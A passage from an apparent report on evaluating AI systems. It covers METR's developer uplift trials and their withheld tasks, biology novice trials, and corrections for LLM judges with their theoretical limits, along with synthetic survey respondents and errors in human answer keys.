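Experts also earn far more per hour than crowdworkers. Those in STREAM's invented example are paid $200 an hour, and the estimate for 32-hour tasks implies over $300. Neither figure is a market price, but both suggest $100 an hour is low for scarce specialists.

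AI companies probably make the shortage worse. They also need the skills METR's contractors have, including for paid work on training models. An expert who can earn the same for short training tasks has little reason to spend a week on one evaluation problem and risk missing the bonus. An independent evaluator may then have to outbid the companies whose models it is testing, or settle for the experts those companies don't hire. Settling would weaken the baseline, because slower experts would make the tasks look longer and the models more capable.

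## Control groups that must work without AI

Even when evaluators find enough skilled people, those people may refuse to work without AI. An uplift trial needs some participants to give it up for at least some tasks. Few people would have minded in 2022, but a programmer who now hands much of her work to an AI agent would have to spend days on tasks she could otherwise finish in hours.

The control arm can fail in three ways. People can decline to join, join but withhold the tasks they most want AI for, or agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. Secret use dilutes the measured effect, and monitoring catches some of it. But monitoring can't detect people who never signed up or tasks that nobody submitted. A trial's average result can therefore be misleading even when its participants are honest and its records are accurate.

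### METR's first developer trial

METR's two trials of AI for programmers ran into all three problems. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), ran from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

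Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, developers couldn't seem more productive with AI by splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The ban covered all generative AI, including LLM-based autocomplete, but not search engines, although some of them use AI.

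Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues think AI was of little help to people who already knew a large, complicated project well. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up its code.

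Few developers seem to have broken the ban, since the researchers found only three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Some developers also chose not to use AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks with labelled recordings. The 19% is therefore the effect of being allowed to use AI, which may differ from the effect of using it.

Sixteen developers are also a small sample for a general claim. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Repeated trials could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to 193% more. The estimated probability that AI slowed people down on average was between 66% and 79%, so the trial is weaker evidence of a general slowdown than its headline result suggests.

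### The second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among developers. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported separate results for returning and new developers.

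| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The returning developers are the closest comparison to the first trial, but they are the ten of the original 16 who were willing to give up AI again. One of the original developers was torn about the invitation and explained, "I really like using AI!"

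METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most.

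This argument assumes that developers can tell where AI helps. The first trial gives reason to doubt that, because developers in it believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But a developer who says AI cuts a task from 20 hours to two would have to be very wrong for it to save no time at all. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, even if developers exaggerate its size.

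Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This undermines the randomisation, because if people abandon the tasks that go slowest without AI, unaided work looks faster than it is and AI looks less useful.

Even the time spent on a task became hard to measure. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and struggled to say how many hours they had spent on each task. Some also said that the quality of the finished code differed between the two conditions, which a comparison of times does not measure.

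METR still thinks AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so. But it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### How withheld tasks bias the average

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her work from 40 hours to 29.6, a saving of 26%. If she leaves the four tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%.

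If only 40% of developers withhold these four tasks and the rest submit everything, the measured saving is 21%. That error is fairly small, and METR similarly argues that the bias is limited because most developers and tasks are unaffected. But withholding tasks can also reverse a result. If AI made the six ordinary tasks 10% slower instead of faster, it would still save 14% over all ten, but a trial without the other four would show a slowdown.

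A few extreme tasks can matter even more. Adding one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI to the original ten raises the total saving from 26% to 47%. METR's first trial analysed the logarithm of time, which stops long tasks from dominating the average. With that method, the extra task would raise the saving from 29% to 40%, so a trial that missed it would still greatly underestimate the saving.

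The pay cut probably made developers more selective, although METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause. Suppose a developer has a task that needs four hours without AI or two with it. If she submits it to the trial, she will work three hours on average, one more than she would spend outside it. At $50 an hour, she gets $150 for that extra hour. If the task needs 20 hours without AI or two with it, the average is 11 hours, so she gets $550 for nine extra hours, or $61 each. At the old rate, she would have received $183 for each. Higher pay would bring back some tasks, but it would have to keep rising as AI saved more time.

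### Keeping AI out of biology trials

Biology trials with novices seem to have less trouble keeping a control group, probably because people who have never worked in a laboratory aren't used to doing lab work with AI. In the eight-week laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier, Hong and colleagues also excluded anyone who wouldn't accept random assignment.

Participants worked in four-hour sessions, with the two arms in separate rooms. The study supplied laptops and phones that blocked email and messaging in both arms, and also AI in the control arm. The rules barred everyone from studying the tasks at home, but the researchers had to rely on participants' word for that. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI for help in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion, although others may have used AI without admitting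 it.

Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, 13 from the LLM arm and 12 from the control arm. The even split suggests that the lack of AI didn't drive people away. The two arms also reported similar levels of effort and frustration. But over the eight weeks, control participants became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while participants who had LLMs became less impressed with them.

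As the first section described, the arms with and without LLMs hardly differed in how many people finished the core tasks. Pooling results across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had planned for success rates on the core sequence of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, but both were below 7%. Participants worked about 22,600 hours in total, nearly nine times the human working time in METR's original time-horizon study, and the result was still too imprecise to show whether LLMs helped.

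It also became outdated quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the mid-2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a repeat with newer models could find a larger benefit. A repeat would need new novices, because the original participants have now had eight weeks of practice.

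*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices at a computer instead of a laboratory bench. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without LLMs from task to task. Their alternation was fixed, so the study was only partly randomised. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, worked either with or without LLMs throughout and usually did a single long task.

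The researchers told control participants to use the Google tab that leaves out AI summaries, and they logged every call to the models on the study's own platform, but they couldn't see whether anyone used a chatbot elsewhere. Their main reassurance is that most people who did the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, so they had little to gain by cheating. If some cheated anyway, the true benefit of LLMs was probably greater than the measured factor of 4.16. Much of the gap between this result and the laboratory trial's may exist because a chatbot can answer a written question directly but can only advise someone working at a laboratory bench.

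Flat pay makes studies of misuse less realistic, because a real attacker would be highly motivated. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies, and identified a basic trade-off in which incentives make participants behave more like people with something at stake but also tempt the control arm to cheat. One suggestion from the interviews is an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without a penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. An amnesty takes little effort to offer, but it depends on participants believing they won't be penalized.

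### Whether "unaided" is the right comparison

The case for an unaided control arm is strongest in risk assessment. Measuring how much AI as a whole has added to what a novice could do with books and websites requires a comparison with people who have no AI. Comparing each model only with the last can miss how small improvements add up. If each of four successive models raised novices' success rate by 30%, the rate would nearly triple. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

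Comparing people who use a new model with people who use no AI can exaggerate how much the model's release would help attackers. If a company withholds the model, would-be attackers will still have older ones, including any whose weights are already public. Risk assessors can therefore also use a comparison with existing AI. A trial with three arms (no AI, existing AI and the new model) would provide both comparisons, but it would need about 50% more participants than a trial with two.

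For workplaces, a control group using last year's tools is usually more realistic than one working without AI. An employer in 2026 is more likely to be deciding whether to pay for a better coding agent than whether to ban AI. Even before chatbots, "unaided" programmers had editors that could complete lines of code. Developers who have relied on an agent for a year may also be out of practice without it, or may resent losing it. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If these developers work more slowly than they did before they had AI, the trial will exaggerate how much AI has improved their work.

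The choice of tasks raises a similar difficulty, because people change what they do when AI speeds up some of their work. In an example from METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each of which takes an hour. When AI halves the time needed for each piece of code, she writes four documents and eight pieces of code.

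The old day's work would now take six hours, so by that measure she is 33% more productive. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so by this measure she is 50% more productive. Under METR's assumption about how she values the two kinds of work, the value of what she produces rises by 41%. If AI instead makes coding five times faster, and the coding originally takes five hours, the three figures are 67%, 200% and 124%.

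A trial that lets developers bring their current tasks measures something close to the highest of these figures, because it includes work that people wouldn't have done by hand. When developers withhold tasks, they lower the estimate by removing the ones where AI helps most. The two errors partly cancel, but METR can't tell how large either one is in its data.

Researchers can avoid needing an unaided control group by giving every participant AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed that reason for refusing to take part. However,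 the pilot covered only one task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

### Other designs and what they cost

When researchers set the tasks, as in that pilot, participants also can't hold back the ones they want AI for. METR lists fixed tasks among its options for future studies. But fixed tasks are less realistic. Developers in the first trial worked on code they had known for years, and that familiarity was probably one reason AI slowed them down. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks that found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. Researchers also have to pay for work that participants have no use for. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that having engineers with AI attempt 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that for specialists such as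 AI researchers. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time.

METR also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. People may agree to a few days without AI when they would refuse several months, and supervisors can watch a short session more closely. But the tasks have to be short too. A one-day session can't include a task that takes 20 hours by hand, the kind developers were keeping out of METR's trial.

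Another option is to randomise by person, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers then can't avoid being assigned to do particular tasks without AI, but they risk having no AI for the whole study. METR expects that more of them would therefore decline to join.

Randomising by person also needs a much larger sample. In the first trial, each developer's unaided tasks could be compared with the same developer's AI-assisted ones, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. Assigning whole people would have left eight developers in each arm. If 30% of the variation in task times came from differences between developers, the 246 tasks would then carry about as much information as 46 independent ones, by the standard formula for grouped data:

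equivalent tasks = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the average number per developer (about 15), and *r* is the share of variation that comes from differences between developers.

A company that introduces an AI tool in stages creates a control group without asking anyone to volunteer. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thinks researchers underuse this opportunity, since companies often stagger new products anyway. Researchers need the company's cooperation, and the order of the rollout must not depend on who would benefit most. Staff waiting for the new tool may be using another AI tool.

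Surveys don't require recruiting a control group. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median worker thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to be sceptical of the size of that figure. Its first trial is another good reason, because the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

Researchers can also look for signs of faster progress in an organisation's records. In autumn 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to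 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

That range is wide because there is no control arm to show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

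## Evaluating with fewer people

Evaluators who can't find enough suitable people can try methods that need fewer. A program can mark the answers, an LLM judge can mark most of them while people check a sample, or a language model can simulate the participants.

### Automatic checking

Once a program marks the answers, testing another model takes almost no extra human time. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists and gave them to five AI agents, once with web search and once without. A program could mark the answers because they were all numerical. Physicists would have needed about 500 hours to mark all 500 attempts at an hour each, and no single physicist knows enough to mark more than a fraction of them. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of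 under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

People did most of their work before the test began. The physicists had to find problems from current research that weren't worth publishing and had a known answer that nobody could guess or look up. Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in many equivalent ways. An LLM judge would have made mistakes comparing them, so the researchers rewrote the questions. One physicist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers added a mass, a refractive index and other values, and asked for the rate as a number.

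The marking still took some human judgment. After the final runs, the researchers found that two questions didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they revised the answer key to allow the ones the agents had chosen.

A correct numerical answer is also only indirect evidence of correct reasoning. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point about analytical arguments and adds that each update to such a benchmark requires rechecking the premises, derivations and scoring criteria.

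Proof checkers avoid this problem. If a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, so nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. This is valuable now that AI solves problems that people haven't, such as the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which Chandra and colleagues list among AI's recent results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if a definition is faulty. But reading the statement usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

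Evaluators can also measure an outcome directly, as METR did when it scored participants on how fast their training programs ran. Timing a program doesn't require an expert, but someone has to decide that speed is what matters, since nobody else may be able to maintain the fastest program.

The tasks a program can mark may not be like the tasks people care about. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking about it. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven AI's gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check solutions, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Tasks that a program can mark are therefore also the easiest to train on. An evaluation made up only of such tasks will probably exaggerate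 a model's ability at other work, and the evaluator can't find out by how much without testing that work too.

### Correcting an LLM judge

When no program can mark the answers, an LLM judge can mark a large number while people mark a small random sample. Suppose a judge passes 77% of a model's answers to 20,000 questions. People mark 200 more and pass 72% of them, while the judge passes 80% of the same 200. By the judge's standards, the model did a little better on those 200 than on the rest, so 72% is probably slightly too high. The corrected estimate is:

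estimate = human score on the sample − *λ* × (judge's score on the sample − judge's score on the rest)

Here *λ* is a weight that depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. If *λ* is 0.7, the estimate is 72 − 0.7 × (80 − 77), or 69.9%. Even if the judge is far too lenient overall, its leniency raises both of its scores and cancels out in the subtraction.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's marks and the human marks, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. When the judge has marked a very large number of answers, its score on the rest has almost no sampling error. The variance of the estimate is then:

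variance = (*σ*² − 2*λρσσ*ⱼ + *λ*²*σ*ⱼ²) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of answers that people marked, *σ* is the standard deviation of the human marks and *σ*ⱼ is that of the judge's marks. The variance is smallest when *λ* = *ρσ*/*σ*ⱼ, which leaves:

variance = *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²) / *n*

Without the judge, *n* human labels would give a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Adding the judge therefore makes *n* human labels as precise as *n* / (1 − *ρ*²) labels without it, a number called the effective sample size.

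| Correlation (*ρ*) | Gain | Effective size of 200 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 220 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 267 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 392 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 2,051 |

A judge has to be very good before it saves much human work. In the example, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the margin of error from about 6.4 points to 4.5. The judge also has to mark many more answers than people do. If it marked only 800 answers beyond the 200 that people marked, a correlation of 0.9 would give a gain of 2.8 times instead of about 5.

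*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, much like the earlier correction for AI detectors. According to the paper, most evaluators either treat the judge's marks as correct or rely on rough fixes, such as averaging over several prompts.

When an automated judge grades free-text answers, people have to mark a new sample for each model to measure the judge's errors, because it may score one model too high and another too low. For a multiple-choice test, people can write the answer key once and use it for every model.

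### A limit for the newest models

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if it is no more accurate than the model it is judging. The model's accuracy is its true score, and the judge's accuracy is how often its pass-or-fail verdicts on that model's answers are correct. If the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the model's, then *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the gain 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) can't exceed two.

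To see why, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge's verdict is also correct on 900 of the 1,000 answers. The judge has to find the model's 100 mistakes but makes 100 of its own, so its usefulness depends on which answers it misjudges.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers it fails | Truly wrong answers among them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails 100 good answers | 200 | 100 | 1.8 times |
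| It fails 50 good answers and passes 50 bad ones | 100 | 50 | 1.25 times |
| It passes all 100 bad answers | 0 | 0 | None |

The first row shows the best such a judge can do. For models that make fewer mistakes, the best possible gain approaches two but never exceeds it. The last judge is useless because it passes everything, yet its verdicts are right 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate is poor evidence that a judge will save human work.

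Agreement offers even less protection against error if the evaluator skips the correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement, the figure for LLM judges and experts on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, could overestimate or underestimate a model's score by up to 15 points. In the worst case, two models' true scores would have to differ by more than 30 points before the evaluator could be sure which was better.

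A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The better a model is, the more often it disagrees with the judge, so the lower the judge scores it. Real cases are less extreme. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the answer key for MMLU, the order of the top ten models changed a lot but didn't reverse.

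The theorem applies when people correctly label a random sample of questions, and both they and the judge give pass-or-fail marks. The correction must also be unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average, and must use only the marks, not the content of the questions. For judges that give probabilities instead, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for the standard correction. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each can help a little, though in their tests it rarely gave a gain above two for the newest models.

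The most important condition is that the judge is no better at marking than the model is at answering. Some tasks are much easier to mark than to do, such as a crossword, which takes far longer to fill in than to check against the solution. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain rises to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. An evaluator testing a small model can use a much stronger one as the judge, but when the model being tested is the strongest available, the judge can be better only if the task is easier to mark than to do.

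In practice, the savings are smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues found that on MMLU and MT-Bench, with pass-or-fail marks, gains exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. In earlier studies of the same kind of correction, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses. Halving a $100,000 bill for expert labels is worth doing, but the evaluator would still have to pay experts the other $50,000.

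The limit also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are judging, their labels are worth little compared with an expert's, no matter how many the evaluator buys.

### When the human labels come from a chatbot

The correction assumes that people marked the sample themselves. If a share *c* of their marks secretly come from the same model as the judge, the measured correlation rises to roughly:

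measured correlation = (1 − *c*)*ρ* + *c*

If the true correlation is 0.7 and 30% of marks are copied, the measured correlation is 0.79. The evaluator would think the judge had multiplied the human sample by 2.7, when the true gain is at most 2.0.

The copied marks also hide some of the judge's bias. Suppose the judge passes 8 percentage points too many answers. Marks that raters made themselves would remove the whole error, but with 30% of the marks copied, the corrected score is still 2.4 points too high. Collecting more marks won't reduce this error if the same share is copied. If only 1% are copied, both errors are negligible. They are also smaller when raters use a different chatbot from the judge, as long as the two chatbots don't make the same mistakes.

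Some studies openly mix human and model labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The agreement figures therefore mostly show how well one model agrees with another, and all the models came from the same family. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) used the consensus of LLM judges for part of one task's answer key. Both papers say that this weakens their results. Raters who secretly use chatbots create the same problem, but the evaluator can't report it without knowing about it.

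Hidden AI use can also make an LLM judge's bias look like a human preference. LLM judges often prefer longer answers, and evaluators may want to remove that preference. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing it made a judge worse at finding the best of a set of summaries, because the human raters had also scored longer ones higher. The same happened on a second dataset, where the "correct" ranking came from GPT-4. The longer summaries in the first dataset may have been better, but in the second, the judge and GPT-4 may just share a preference. If human raters copy their ratings from a chatbot, an evaluator may conclude that people prefer long answers when only the chatbot does.

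### Simulated participants

Replacing the participants would save the most human time. In a synthetic survey, a language model answers as if it were a person with a given age, sex, party and other traits. A digital twin is a more detailed version that uses a profile of one real person to predict that person's answers. The appeal is mostly lower cost. *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article carried by the radio station AM 920 The Answer, says that one company charges tens of thousands of dollars to ask 1,000 people questions for ten minutes.

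In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

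The overall result can hide errors like these. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. If the twins' answers put support at 90% and 20%, the overall figure of 55% is still correct, but the figure for each group is off by 20 points.

The survey company Verasight found a similar weakness in four experiments, described in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns). One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions it was off by as much as 12.8 points, and newer models didn't help. The system may have done well on the familiar questions because its training data included many polls that asked them.

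In a separate study, *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight asked 2,000 US adults questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. It then had a language model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. The predictions did not reproduce the pattern of human answers on either political or non-political questions.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew believes that measuring public opinion requires talking to the public, so neither is neutral about synthetic surveys. But Pew doesn't sell surveys in competition with synthetic ones, and its findings support the same general conclusion as Verasight's.

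Asking more simulated people makes the result more precise but no more accurate. The machine learning researcher who wrote the radio station's article warns that different prompts, settings and model versions can produce very different answers. If a company updates its model between two synthetic surveys, an apparent shift in public opinion may come entirely from the update.

These weaknesses matter a lot in AI evaluation because evaluators often study new things. No old polls exist on how people react to a chatbot released last week. Simulated people are even less suitable for a human baseline, since the evaluator would be comparing one AI system with another's prediction of how people perform. They are also less suitable for an uplift trial, because a model simulating a novice may not make a novice's mistakes.

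Simulated answers can still help if real people answer the same questions, because the correction for LLM judges works here too and doesn't assume the simulated answers are accurate. The gain is modest. If the correlation between people's answers and their twins' predictions is 0.5, interviews with 1,000 people are as precise as interviews with 1,333 would be without the twins.

### When people are the weaker judges

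All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but the labels are sometimes wrong. Chandra and colleagues first thought that GPT-6 Astra had made errors on several physics problems besides the one it did fail. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case.

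Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 6% of its answers that are marked wrong are actually right. If it is right 98% of the time, that share rises to about two-thirds. So when a very strong model's answer is marked wrong, the evaluator should suspect the key as much as the model.

Experts can also look for mistakes in a key by rechecking only the disputed answers, which takes little time because there are few of them. But this method misses mistakes that the model and the key share, and these are more likely because some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems. It would be safer for experts to recheck some of the undisputed answers as well, and to redo the disputed ones before they see what the model wrote.

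Chandra and colleagues conclude that some leading models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. This conclusion isn't based on a human baseline, because no group of people took the test. The closest substitute is the physicists' own solutions, several of which were wrong even though the physicists had chosen the problems. They might have been more careful if they had been preparing the results for publication. Still, GPT-6 Astra's result leaves little room for anyone to do better on these problems.

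In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs, but METR staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the move toward more creative tasks. He wasn't surprised by the result and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

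The two results are consistent because the experts had different roles. A physicist who has made a mistake can redo the calculation and see that the model was right. METR had no such check for whether an evaluation is useful, so it relied on the opinion of the people who would use it. That is a sensible standard for evaluations intended for METR, but researchers elsewhere might have liked some of the designs. Scorers may also be harsher on a design if they know a model produced it.

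Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression of agents in physics. They say that when they asked agents for new research problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person might find uninteresting. They also say that agents are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when stuck. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

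Even when a model is more accurate than people overall, people may catch some of its mistakes. In the 2026 study of human-AI complementarity described earlier, fact-checkers were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of items. Combining the two could therefore raise the model's accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points, and a gain that large would require always knowing which of them to believe.

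In practice nobody does. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model is right on 80% of true-or-false claims and the fact-checkers on 65%. They would disagree on 32.8% of claims, and the fact-checkers would be right in only 27% of those disagreements. An organisation that always sided with its fact-checkers would be 15 percentage points less accurate than the model alone. If the fact-checkers overruled the model only when they felt sure, and did so in half of the disagreements where they were right and a fifth of those where they were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy would almost cancel out.

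People are therefore most useful where they can tell when they know better than the model. A stronger model than GPT-5-mini would probably make fewer mistakes for them to catch. People who see a model's suggestion first tend to adopt it, as Schroeder and colleagues found with GPT-4's labels. If fact-checkers instead give their own verdict first, their disagreements with the model are better evidence of where it may be wrong.
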